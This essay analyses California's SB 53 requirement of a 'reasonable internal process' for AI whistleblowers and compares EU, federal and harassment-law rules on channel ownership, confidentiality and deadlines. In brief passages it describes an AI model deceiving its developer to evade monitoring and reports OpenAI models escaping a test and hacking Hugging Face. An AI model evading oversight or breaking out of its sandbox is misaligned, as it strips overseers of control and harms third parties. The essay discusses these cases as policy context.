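# What counts as a "reasonable internal process" for AI whistleblowing, and how company lawyers and implicated executives deter disclosure

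## The California rule on internal reporting and what it leaves undefined

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger at the organisation they work for, either to someone inside it or to an outside authority. Many employers provide an internal channel for these reports, such as a hotline, a web form, or a named person in the compliance department. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to give certain employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting dangers and violations anonymously, but does not define "reasonable".

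In a hypothetical case, a large AI company has publicly committed to test each new model before release for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A week before a release, a safety researcher can't find the test results, and a colleague says a senior executive told the team to skip the test. It is unclear whom the researcher should tell. The researcher's manager works for that executive, and the company's web form for concerns goes to the legal department, which advises the same executive every day. The researcher could call the state Attorney General, but that is a large step when the results may only have been misplaced.

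The *implicated executive* is the senior manager whose conduct or decisions a report calls into question. The *channel owner* is the person or department that receives reports, decides what to investigate and controls the records. Problems arise when the channel owner is the implicated executive, works for that executive, or is a lawyer whose client is the company. On its face, SB 53 permits all three arrangements.

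### What the clause requires

The rule, section 1107.1(e) of California's Labor Code (reproduced in full by FindLaw), applies only to a "large frontier developer". *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, describes this as a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than about 10^26 computing operations and that had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer with less revenue still must not retaliate, but it need not provide an internal reporting channel.

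Only a "covered employee" has a right to use the channel. That means an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a term with four branches:

1. someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and injury or loss of property follows;
2. a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or suffers injury;
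4. a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The researcher in the example, who works on tests for biological weapons, is very probably covered, but a product engineer who notices the same missing results may not be. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the definition can be read broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, because they protect the model weights. On a narrow reading, it covers only those members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. LawAI expects that a court may have to settle the matter.

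When the bill came before the state Senate in April 2025, it let any employee of a developer use the internal reporting channel, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *CalCompute* (2025). It already contained the phrase "reasonable internal process" and left it undefined. Amendments in early September 2025 limited the channel to covered employees, and the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) lists the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections among the late changes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies feared for their trade secrets and public image, and that the sponsors were looking for a balance. Those fears are a reason to limit who may take information outside the company, but a poor reason to limit who may report internally, since the company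 already owns the secrets.

A covered employee may report either of two things. The first is that the company's activities present a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be one of three types: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The second is a violation of the Act's own transparency rules, which is much easier for the researcher to show. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply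 with it. If the developer committed to the test in its framework, skipping the test is a violation, and the researcher need not estimate how many people the model might kill.

The employee must be able to report anonymously, and the company must send the employee a monthly update on the status of its investigation and on what it has done in response. A simple drop box is therefore not enough, because the company must be able to reply to someone whose name it does not know. The clause leaves the method to the company. It also sets no deadline for starting or finishing an investigation, and a company that wrote "under review" every month would arguably comply with its wording.

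Finally, the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. LawAI considers this the most important feature of the channel because it lets the board see what employees are worried about and gives it a check on the people who handle the reports.

### The exception for an accused officer or director

The company's duty to share reports with its officers and directors each quarter does not require it to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. If the executive in the example is an officer, the company does not have to show the executive the researcher's report at the end of the quarter.

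This exception is sensible but narrow. Read literally, it only lifts a duty to share, so it doesn't forbid anyone from telling the accused officer another way, or from telling the officer's deputy. It covers only a quarterly distribution, which may take place weeks after the report came in. It also doesn't restrict who runs the channel, so the accused officer, or someone whose pay and promotion that officer decides, may open the report the day it arrives, judge whether it deserves an investigation, and draft the monthly replies.

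The trigger is also narrow. If the researcher, out of caution, writes only that the results are missing and names nobody, the report contains no allegation against an officer, and the company must share it with all the officers, including the executive. The channel owner is the natural person to decide whether a message counts as a disclosure under the Act or is merely a grievance for the personnel department, and then, in doubtful cases, whether it amounts to an allegation against a particular officer. The accuracy of the board's quarterly view depends on both decisions.

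LawAI thinks the Act would be better if it explained more fully what makes an internal channel reasonable. It worries that a company could put the channel under its in-house lawyers, who would owe their duty to the company rather than the whistleblower, or under an executive who could be the subject of a disclosure. LawAI says either arrangement might deter people from reporting, though how often this happens is an empirical question. The Act almost certainly allows both arrangements unless a court finds them unreasonable.

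The choice of who owns the channel matters even to an employee who is not deterred from reporting. The Act's ban on retaliation, in subdivision (a) of the same section, covers disclosures to four kinds of recipient: the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another *covered* employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. A company lawyer who owns the channel may be neither the employee's superior nor a covered employee, and an outside firm that answers the hotline is certainly neither. Read literally, the ban might therefore not cover some reports made through the very channel the Act requires. A court would probably avoid such a perverse result, and LawAI reads the Act as clearly protecting those entitled to use the channel. A company could remove the doubt by giving ownership to someone on the statutory list, but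 the clause does not require it to.

### Protection from retaliation

To use the channel, an employee needs only to believe *in good faith*, meaning honestly, that the information shows a danger or a violation. But to be protected from retaliation afterwards, the employee must have *reasonable cause to believe* it, meaning grounds that a reasonable person would accept.

The researcher's evidence is an empty folder and a colleague's remark. Suppose the test did take place, but another team stored the results elsewhere and the colleague misheard. The researcher was honest and entitled to use the channel. If the company worked out who wrote the report and dismissed them, its lawyers could argue that an empty folder and a rumour do not amount to reasonable cause. LawAI points out that an employee who loses this argument has no claim under section 1107.1(a). The gap matters most for early and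 uncertain warnings, which an internal channel is best placed to resolve.

The statute protects a reasonable belief about a foreseeable risk, so it can apply before any harm occurs. Some critics overstate the difficulty of qualifying, and their readings don't fit the text well. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that had supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause the required amount of damage. The newspaper concluded that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred. LawAI calls the reasonable-cause standard friendly to whistleblowers by ordinary measures and consistent with earlier California law. The threshold of 50 casualties is unusual, and LawAI contrasts it with New York's law, under which significant harm to a single person can suffice.

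An older statute fills part of the gap. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects all employees in California who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law to a government agency, a superior, or another employee with authority to investigate. SB 53 expressly leaves this protection in place. The product engineer who saw the missing results is therefore protected when reporting the breach of the published framework, whether or not the engineer is a covered employee, and even if the recipient is a lawyer. But section 1102.5 does not protect reports of a danger that breaks no law; only covered employees can be protected for those. An engineer who is not covered may also lack access to the anonymous channel, since the company need only open it to covered employees.

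The remedies for retaliation are fairly strong, at least in court. The employee must first show, on the balance of probabilities, that the report contributed to the dismissal or other reprisal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding. An appeal does not suspend the order. A successful plaintiff can recover attorney's fees. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the Act does not spell out back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, as other whistleblower laws typically do. LawAI thinks a plaintiff would still be entitled to damages. The Act's remedies are in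 addition to those under other laws, which supports LawAI's view, though Luskin is surely right that the omission invites litigation.

According to LawAI, the state's Labor Commissioner can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is one fifty-thousandth of the revenue a company must have to count as large. Breaches of the transparency rules carry penalties of up to $1 million each, but the provision that Kodama and Chen quote for this covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow the framework, and does not mention bad internal channels.

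It is unclear who can make a company fix a bad reporting channel before anyone suffers retaliation. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes a right to sue for whistleblowers who face retaliation or unlawful restrictions on reporting, but describes no such right for the Act's other provisions. Yet the section provides for attorney's fees in a successful action over "a violation of this section", and that section includes the duty to provide a reasonable process. An employee might therefore be able to sue over the channel itself, though it would take an unusually determined employee to do so.

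### Anonymity without confidentiality

SB 53 requires anonymity but not confidentiality, and people often confuse the two. A report is *anonymous* when the channel owner does not know who made it. It is *confidential* when someone does know, or could work it out, and rules limit who else may learn the name and what anyone may do with it. If anonymity fails by accident, confidentiality rules still bind the people who learn the name.

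In the example, anonymity could fail quickly. Perhaps five people knew that the test was due that week, and one of them had asked where the results were. The web form may collect no name, but whoever reads the report can guess its author. LawAI notes that companies face no explicit ban on seeking out an internal whistleblower's identity, and that limiting the channel to covered employees makes the search easier because there are fewer suspects. SB 53 does not require a confidentiality rule that would forbid the search or forbid the reader to pass a guess on to the executive.

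Luskin, a researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, raised the same objection within weeks of the Act's signing. She found that the Act requires anonymity for internal disclosures but mentions confidentiality mainly for developers' reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It mentions confidentiality for employees once, in a provision that bars the Attorney General from publishing information that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality. She thinks people need explicit guarantees of both anonymity and confidentiality before they feel safe coming forward.

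SB 53's lack of a confidentiality requirement for internal reports looks odder beside the rules for the state's own hotline, which covered employees may also use. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, an older section of the Labor Code requires the Attorney General, or the agency that takes up the call, to keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. LawAI's complaint that the external channels lack any confidentiality requirement is therefore too broad. The hotline's confidentiality is limited, but SB 53 provides none for a researcher who writes to the employer, which has far more power to retaliate and far more clues to the author's identity.

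### The case for leaving the standard open

Some people defend vague rules. SB 53 follows an approach that a working group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes this as trusting companies, which hold most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk practices while giving public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise defends mandated transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

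Applied to internal channels, the argument for a flexible standard is roughly that companies differ too much for one fixed rule. One may be a laboratory with a small legal team and a board that meets often, and another may be a division of a conglomerate with a long-established compliance department. A statute that named the same channel owner for both would suit one of them badly. Companies also tend to do no more than a fixed rule requires. A "reasonable" standard can become stricter as better practice spreads, and a court or an agency can hold a company to the newer standard without waiting for the legislature. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, criticize the Act but argue that companies will improve their internal policies if the state builds expertise and handles whistleblowers' reports well itself, with secure channels and strong confidentiality policies.

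Differences between companies are a persuasive reason to leave the process undefined, but fast-moving technology is a less persuasive one. It makes sense to leave the test for dangerous capabilities open, because nobody knows what the right one will look like in three years. But the reason for not sending a complaint to the person it accuses doesn't depend on the state of machine learning. A rule that no implicated executive may own the reporting channel or supervise its owner would fit a company of any size and would need no updating.

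The clause also provides little verification. The company need not publish its procedure, file it with the state, or report how many disclosures it received and what happened to them. The quarterly updates go to the company's own leadership. An undefined standard becomes stricter only if outsiders can see what companies do and object to it, and section 1107.1 does not expressly authorize any agency to define "reasonable." Without such pressure, the standard may settle at whatever most companies do.

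The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups also objected to vagueness, but in another part of the section. In a letter that the legislature's floor analysis reproduces, they complained that terms such as "specific and substantial danger" are inherently subjective, and they asked for a bright line on what employees can report. If that request is fair, employees can also fairly ask for certainty about who will read their reports.

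### The position in December 2026

The state does not appear to have published a list of large frontier developers. As of January 26, 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI as one. It classed xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, as a frontier developer but not a large one, relying only on public knowledge of how much computing power each company had used in training. Three days later, Kodama and Chen named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as developers governed by California and European rules, without sorting them into tiers. When Anthropic wrote to the legislature in support of the bill, it described itself as one of the developers the bill would govern. OpenAI can therefore safely be counted as a large frontier developer, Google and Anthropic very probably qualify too, and xAI may. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues still listed which companies the rules should cover among the choices California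 had to make in putting the Act into practice.

No known amendment, Attorney General guidance, enforcement action or court ruling addresses what makes an internal process reasonable. Amendments are harder to rule out, because the legislature passed a large slate of AI bills in 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that by mid-September the governor had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits, while others on employment and AI developers awaited a decision. None of the bills is known to amend section 1107.1(e). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update the law.

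Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that OpenAI's own models escaped a test in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the state considered the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The episode is relevant to internal channels because the state may depend on an employee to raise an incident that the company has no duty to report.

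One lawsuit raises a similar problem but will probably not lead a court to interpret the clause. Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in California in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, rejected proposals for safety mechanisms and then dismissed Kim shortly before a presentation on AI safety to the company's leadership. If that is true, the concerns went to the person they were about. But Kim was dismissed in September 2025, more than three months before SB 53 took effect, so the claims of retaliation and wrongful discharge will most likely be decided under older California law.

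## What other laws and standards require of an internal channel

SB 53 does not define a reasonable process, but legislatures, courts and agencies have written rules for internal complaint channels for decades, mostly to address fraud and sexual harassment. Some of those rules already apply to large AI companies for other kinds of reports. None of them binds a California court interpreting section 1107.1(e), but a judge or an Attorney General looking for a standard would probably start with them. The rules show what other lawmakers thought a company could manage, but not whether employees trust the resulting channels.

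### The European Union's directive

The most complete general rule is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. Each member state must pass a national law that meets the directive, and that law then binds companies. Under Article 8, every private company with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, which it may run itself or hand to an outside provider under the same safeguards.

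Article 9 requires the company to acknowledge a report within seven days. The company must designate an "impartial person or department" to follow the report up diligently and stay in touch with the reporter. Within three months of acknowledging the report, it must tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do, and why. It must also tell its workers how to report to the public authorities instead.

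Article 16 bars disclosure of the reporter's identity to anyone except the staff authorised to handle reports, unless the reporter explicitly consents. The same rule covers any information from which someone could deduce the identity. The only other exception is disclosure that the law requires in an official investigation or court proceedings, and the reporter normally receives notice first. Article 18 requires a record of every report, and Article 23 requires member states to penalise people who breach confidentiality, retaliate or hinder reporting. Under a law that follows Article 16, a reader who guessed that the researcher had written the report about the missing test could not share that guess with the executive.

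Article 9 of the EU directive requires the channel's owner to be impartial but does not define impartiality. Its recitals, which explain the directive but are not binding by themselves, let each company choose the owner as long as the role ensures independence and "absence of conflict of interest". Recital 56 lists officers who could take on the role as a second job in smaller entities, including a legal officer and a chief financial officer, and recital 54 lets outside counsel receive reports. European law therefore does not exclude lawyers from the channel. One could argue that the allowance for smaller entities implies a stricter rule for larger ones, but no article states such a rule. The impartiality requirement more clearly excludes an implicated executive, since nobody is impartial about an accusation against themselves. Where the person with ultimate responsibility took part in the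 breach, recital 62 treats a public authority as better placed to act, and Article 10 lets the worker report directly to that authority.

The directive has a gap that mirrors California's. It guarantees confidentiality, but Article 6 lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports. The researcher would want both confidentiality and the option to report anonymously.

The European deadlines would not help much with the release either. If the launch is a week away, an acknowledgment on the seventh day comes on launch day, and feedback could take another three months. SB 53's monthly update is faster. Deadlines this long protect people against neglect, but someone needs to read a report about an imminent release the day it arrives, and neither law requires that.

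By April 2026, all 27 EU member states had passed laws under the directive, but none fully complied with it, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). The EESC, an EU advisory committee, drew on visits to five countries for its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* and found stronger reporting channels but major gaps in implementation. In *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, Whistleblowing International Network expects businesses to push to raise the threshold from 50 employees to 250, which would narrow the directive but matter little to the largest AI developers.

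### Reports about AI under the directive

The directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026, under Article 87 of that Act. A July 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that Article 87 kept its original date. In a guide for potential whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a general-purpose model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, which violates the Act. They think it is unclear whether the directive protects people who report risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. Excluding these risks would leave a serious gap, because a model can do harm before its developer sells it.

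A whistleblower in Europe still needs a breach of law to report. The directive defines "breach" to include conduct that defeats a law's purpose, but not a danger that no rule addresses. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce certain risks, so a developer that ignores such a risk will often break the Act.

This matters for SB 53 because an AI company with 50 workers in an EU subsidiary must already run an impartial, confidential channel for them. Opening the same channel to their colleagues in California would cost little, so the company would struggle to argue that a confidentiality rule is impracticable.

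The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign as a way to comply with the AI Act. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Signatories commit to a healthy risk culture, for example by keeping risk staff independent and maintaining channels for reporting concerns, but these examples do not establish who should own a channel.

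The AI Office, which enforces the Act for general-purpose models, runs an external channel. Through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions in a secure inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office confirms receipt within seven working days, tells the reporter within fourteen days whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. A company could build the same kind of inbox to give reporters the monthly updates that SB 53 requires.

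### Audit committees and compliance programs

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 301, now part of the U.S. Code's *§ 78j–1. Audit requirements*, makes the audit committee responsible for the internal channel for accounting complaints. Committee members are directors who may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. Perkins Coie's *Whistleblower Provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* explains that the committee must set up one procedure for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints from any source, and another for the "confidential, anonymous submission" of employees' concerns. Congress thus required both confidentiality and anonymity more than two decades before California required only one of them. The same part of the U.S. Code lets the committee hire its own independent lawyers at the company's expense.

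*Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, a 2003 rule from the US securities regulator, the SEC, directs stock exchanges not to list any company that fails to meet the audit committee requirements. But section 301 covers only accounting and auditing at listed companies. A missing safety test at Google's parent, Alphabet, is outside it unless the omission affects the accounts.

Section 301 also requires the audit committee to establish the procedures but does not specify who opens the reports, so the committee can leave the daily work to the company's chief lawyer or a hotline vendor. The section sets no deadline, and Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) pointed out that neither the Act nor the rules under it address what the committee must do with a complaint. Lipman argues in *Improving the Flow of Information to the Audit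 Committee* that in most cases the hotlines failed to get managers to bypass the chief executive or chief financial officer. That judgment relies on data from 2011, but it is plausible, because a line to independent directors does little for people whose careers still depend on those executives.

The US Sentencing Guidelines encourage internal channels but do not require them. If an organisation is convicted, having an effective compliance and ethics program can lower its fine. To qualify, the program must have a well-publicised system through which employees can report crime, or seek guidance about it, without fear of retaliation. The system may allow for anonymity or confidentiality but does not have to. The people who run the program from day to day must have direct access to the board or one of its committees.

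A company ordinarily loses the reduction if a senior executive took part in the offence. Since 2010, it has been able to keep the reduction if the people who run the program report directly to the board, the program detected the offence before outsiders did, the company promptly told the authorities, and nobody who ran the program was complicit. This gives a company a financial reason to create a reporting route that bypasses its executives, at least for crimes.

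Justice Department prosecutors consider the quality of a compliance program when they decide whether to charge a company. Under the September 2024 version of their guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, they ask whether the company has an anonymous reporting mechanism and, if not, why not. They also ask whether employees know about it and feel comfortable using it, how the company decides which reports to investigate, and how it keeps investigations independent and properly documented. Prosecutors ask whether the company measures how fast it responds, but the guidance sets no deadline and doesn't specify who should be responsible for the process.

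ISO 37002, a 2021 guideline from the International Organization for Standardization, bases a whistleblowing system on trust, impartiality and protection. It covers four steps in handling a report: receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding. It only makes recommendations, and SB 53 does not require anyone to follow them. A court might still cite it as a sign of what competent companies do.

### Reports that never leave the company

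A law can encourage internal channels without protecting the people who use them. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report fraud to a supervisor. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a stronger remedy, including double back pay and direct access to a federal court, but it defined a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, reported suspected securities violations to senior management, and the company dismissed him before he had told the SEC anything. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation did not protect him. An SEC rule had extended that protection to people who reported only internally, but the Court found the statutory definition too clear to allow it.

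The decision gives a prudent employee a reason to go to the regulator first, which most companies don't want. SB 53 avoids the worst of this problem because its ban on retaliation covers reports to some people inside the company. But *Digital Realty* suggests that judges may not add a company lawyer or an outside hotline firm to the statute's list of recipients. California's courts tend to be more generous to whistleblowers. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a violation the employer already knew about. Even so, a careful lawyer would probably advise the researcher to send the report to someone on the statutory list as well as through the web form.

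### How harassment law filled in "reasonable"

An undefined standard of this kind has come up before in American employment law. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), a bank argued that it should not be liable for sexual harassment by a branch manager because the employee, Mechelle Vinson, had never used its grievance procedure. The Supreme Court disagreed. The procedure apparently required her to complain first to her supervisor, the man she accused, so it was hardly surprising that she had not used it. The Court added that the bank's argument would have been substantially stronger if its procedures had done more to encourage victims to come forward.

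In 1998 the Court turned the same idea into a rule in two cases decided on the same day, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. Under that rule, an employer is liable for a supervisor's harassment but has a defence if the harassment did not lead to a tangible step such as dismissal or demotion. The employer must prove both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided.

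Beth Ann Faragher was a lifeguard for a city that had a policy against harassment but had failed to distribute it to the beach staff. The policy also included no assurance that employees could bypass a harassing supervisor. The Court held that, on those facts, the city could not have met the standard of reasonable care, and it did not send that question back for trial.

California went further by specifying what an employer's written policy must contain. A state statute requires employers to take all reasonable steps necessary to prevent discrimination and harassment. Under the April 2016 version of section 11023 of title 2 of the California Code of Regulations, the policy's complaint process must offer confidentiality to the extent possible, a timely response, an impartial investigation by qualified personnel, documentation and tracking, options for remedies, and timely closure. The policy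 must not require employees to complain to their immediate supervisor, and it must give them another route, such as a designated company representative, a hotline or an ombudsperson.

An employee cannot sue over a defective process alone, but the state's civil rights agency can seek nonmonetary preventive remedies whether or not it wins an underlying harassment claim. California therefore has a way to get a bad harassment channel fixed before anyone proves that it did harm. Section 1107.1 does not clearly provide an equivalent for AI companies.

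### How far the analogy carries

The rule about accused supervisors transfers best to AI whistleblowing. *Meritor* and *Faragher* rest on people's reluctance to report someone to that same person, which isn't specific to harassment. SB 53 already accounts for this problem in its exception for accused officers and directors. A California court that approved a channel in which the implicated executive opened the reports would have to explain why a safety researcher doesn't deserve a way around her supervisor when the lifeguard in *Faragher* did.

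The rest needs adapting, because section 11023 guarantees a way around only the immediate supervisor. That is often enough for harassment, where the accused is usually one person whose conduct the company does not want to defend. But a decision to skip a safety test may be company policy, approved by the chief executive, so employees need a way to report to someone higher, perhaps directors who took no part in the decision.

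Confidentiality should arguably be stricter for AI reports than for harassment complaints. A harassment investigator often has to put the complainant's account to the accused because the two accounts are the main evidence, which helps explain why the regulation forbids employers to promise complete confidentiality. The researcher's report depends on whether a set of test results exists, and an investigator can check that without revealing who raised the question. The "qualified personnel" also need different expertise for AI reports. An experienced personnel officer can judge whether a manager's messages were abusive, but probably not whether a substitute test for biological risk was adequate.

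Another difference is that the law defines harassment as a wrong, while a dangerous decision may break no law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, cite federal and Illinois statutes that protect reports of danger even where nobody has broken a law. Those statutes determine who is protected, but not how an employer should investigate.

The legal mechanisms differ even more than the subject. Under federal law, an employer with a poor harassment procedure can lose its defence. California law makes employers strictly liable for harassment by supervisors, but a sound procedure can still reduce the damages, as the state's Supreme Court held in 2003. An AI company with a poor channel faces no comparable consequence. The agency that issued section 11023 also had authority to make rules, which section 1107.1 does not expressly give to anyone.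 A judge could draw on the regulation's contents, but only by analogy.

Whistleblowers should not want one part of the harassment doctrine to apply to them. Under *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, an employee who unreasonably fails to use the internal procedure can lose the case. SB 53 lets the researcher go straight to the Attorney General, but if courts imported the whole doctrine, employees would have to use the internal channel before going outside.

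### New laws and proposals for AI

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires a "reasonable internal process" in wording copied almost exactly from California's SB 53. It includes the same exception for accused officers and directors, and it doesn't define "reasonable" either. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce it.

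Enforcement of the channel looks weak. The Illinois law does not list failures of the internal process among those that carry civil penalties, and it creates no private right to sue. From 2028 each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, but as METR describes it, the audit checks compliance with the rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports, which are in a different part of the law. Illinois may protect a researcher with an honest but poorly supported belief better than California does, because an amendment to the state's general Whistleblower Act bars retaliation for disclosing a violation in good faith.

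Senator Charles Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) lists what current and former employees and contractors could report under it: violations of federal law connected with AI, security failures that could let others acquire the technology, and failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill addresses retaliation and would not require companies to provide an internal channel. It would still put some pressure on companies that have one, because ignoring an internal warning could itself become reportable. The bill was still a proposal in January 2026, and no enactment is known since. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

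Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, address ownership of the channel most directly. They recommend an anonymous and confidential internal process that is independent of executive management and the legal team. They consider board governance best practice, and would ideally let employees use the channel to report directly to the board. They also recommend monthly updates and quarterly sharing, which SB 53 already includes.

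The guide would close both gaps that critics see in California's clause, but it is a short list from advocates of whistleblower protection and leaves several questions unanswered. Ganz and Koch do not explain who would investigate if neither the executives nor the lawyers ran the channel. They apply the seven-day and three-month deadlines, and the requirement for technical expertise, to public agencies but not to companies, although their argument for deadlines, that people who expect no action will not report, applies equally to companies. They also recommend quarterly sharing with officers and directors without repeating California's exception for anyone the report accuses, so a legislature that copied the list word for word would omit that protection.

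### The objection that detailed rules invite box-ticking

A company can comply with a list of procedures and still learn nothing from its employees if it acknowledges a report on the seventh day, files a record and does nothing more. There is some evidence of this in the EU, where every member state now has a law but major gaps remain in practice. Section 301 is another example. It led most public companies to set up hotlines, but according to Lipman, few managers used them to report the people at the top. A detailed rule may even make matters worse if a company can use its completed checklist as proof that the process was reasonable.

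This is a good objection to rules about paperwork, but it has less force against rules about who may do what. If the law bars an implicated executive from seeing a report, the company cannot comply by adding a form. It may try to evade the rule through a deputy, but an employee or a court can recognise that as a breach. An open standard does not prevent box-ticking either, because a company can adopt an empty procedure and call it reasonable.

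Harassment law suggests a way to combine the two. California specifies a minimum for the complaint process while keeping the broader duty to take all reasonable steps. In *Faragher*, the city had a policy but lost because it had not distributed the policy to beach employees and the policy gave them no way to bypass their supervisors. Regulators can also look at results. U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*, a review for anti-corruption practitioners, lists measures such as the number of cases, their outcomes, how long they take, and whether staff know the channel exists. These measures are harder to fake than a policy document, though an absence of reports can mean either that nothing is wrong or that nobody trusts the channel.

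### Candidate requirements

The table sorts the possible requirements by how much support SB 53 gives them. The inferences rest on the clause's evident purpose, to let employees warn the company's leadership without exposing themselves. A company could reply that the legislature wrote one exception for accused officers and could have written more, especially with the European directive available as a model. That reply is strongest against fixed deadlines and a right of appeal, and weakest against a ban on accused owners, because without that ban the clause would often fail to serve its purpose.

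| Requirement | What SB 53 states | What its purpose supports | What would need new rules | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Nothing | Nobody handles a report about their own conduct | Independence from all executives and the legal department | Ganz and Koch; Sarbanes-Oxley section 301 |
| Bypass for accused persons | The duty of quarterly sharing does not extend to an accused officer or director | The accused has no part in receiving, investigating or answering the report | Exclusion of the accused's deputies and subordinates | *Faragher*; California's harassment regulation |
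| Deadlines | Monthly updates to the reporter; quarterly sharing with leadership | Prompt reading of urgent reports | Fixed limits for acknowledging, assessing and closing a report | European Union directive, Article 9 |
| Confidentiality | Anonymity only | No attempt to identify an anonymous reporter | A duty to protect names and identifying details, with penalties | European Union directive, Article 16 |
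| Technical expertise | Nothing | Someone who understands the report assesses it | Set qualifications, or access to outside experts | "Qualified personnel" in California's harassment regulation |
| Appeal | Nothing | Very little | Review by a second person or a board committee | No close model; the EU directive lets the reporter go to an authority |
| Records | Nothing express, though updates and sharing presuppose some | The company keeps each report and its response | Retention periods, limits on access, outside inspection | European Union directive, Article 18 |
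| Board access | Quarterly sharing with officers and directors | Directors see an accurate and complete account | A direct route from the employee to the board | Ganz and Koch; US Sentencing Guidelines, for compliance staff |

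## Whom a company's lawyers serve when an employee reports a danger

The European directive's recitals allow a legal officer to run the reporting channel in a smaller company. Ganz and Koch would keep the legal team away from it, and SB 53 does not specify either approach. The disagreement is more about lawyers' professional duty than their character, because a company lawyer may like the researcher and share their worry about the release but still have to act for the company.

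### The client is the company

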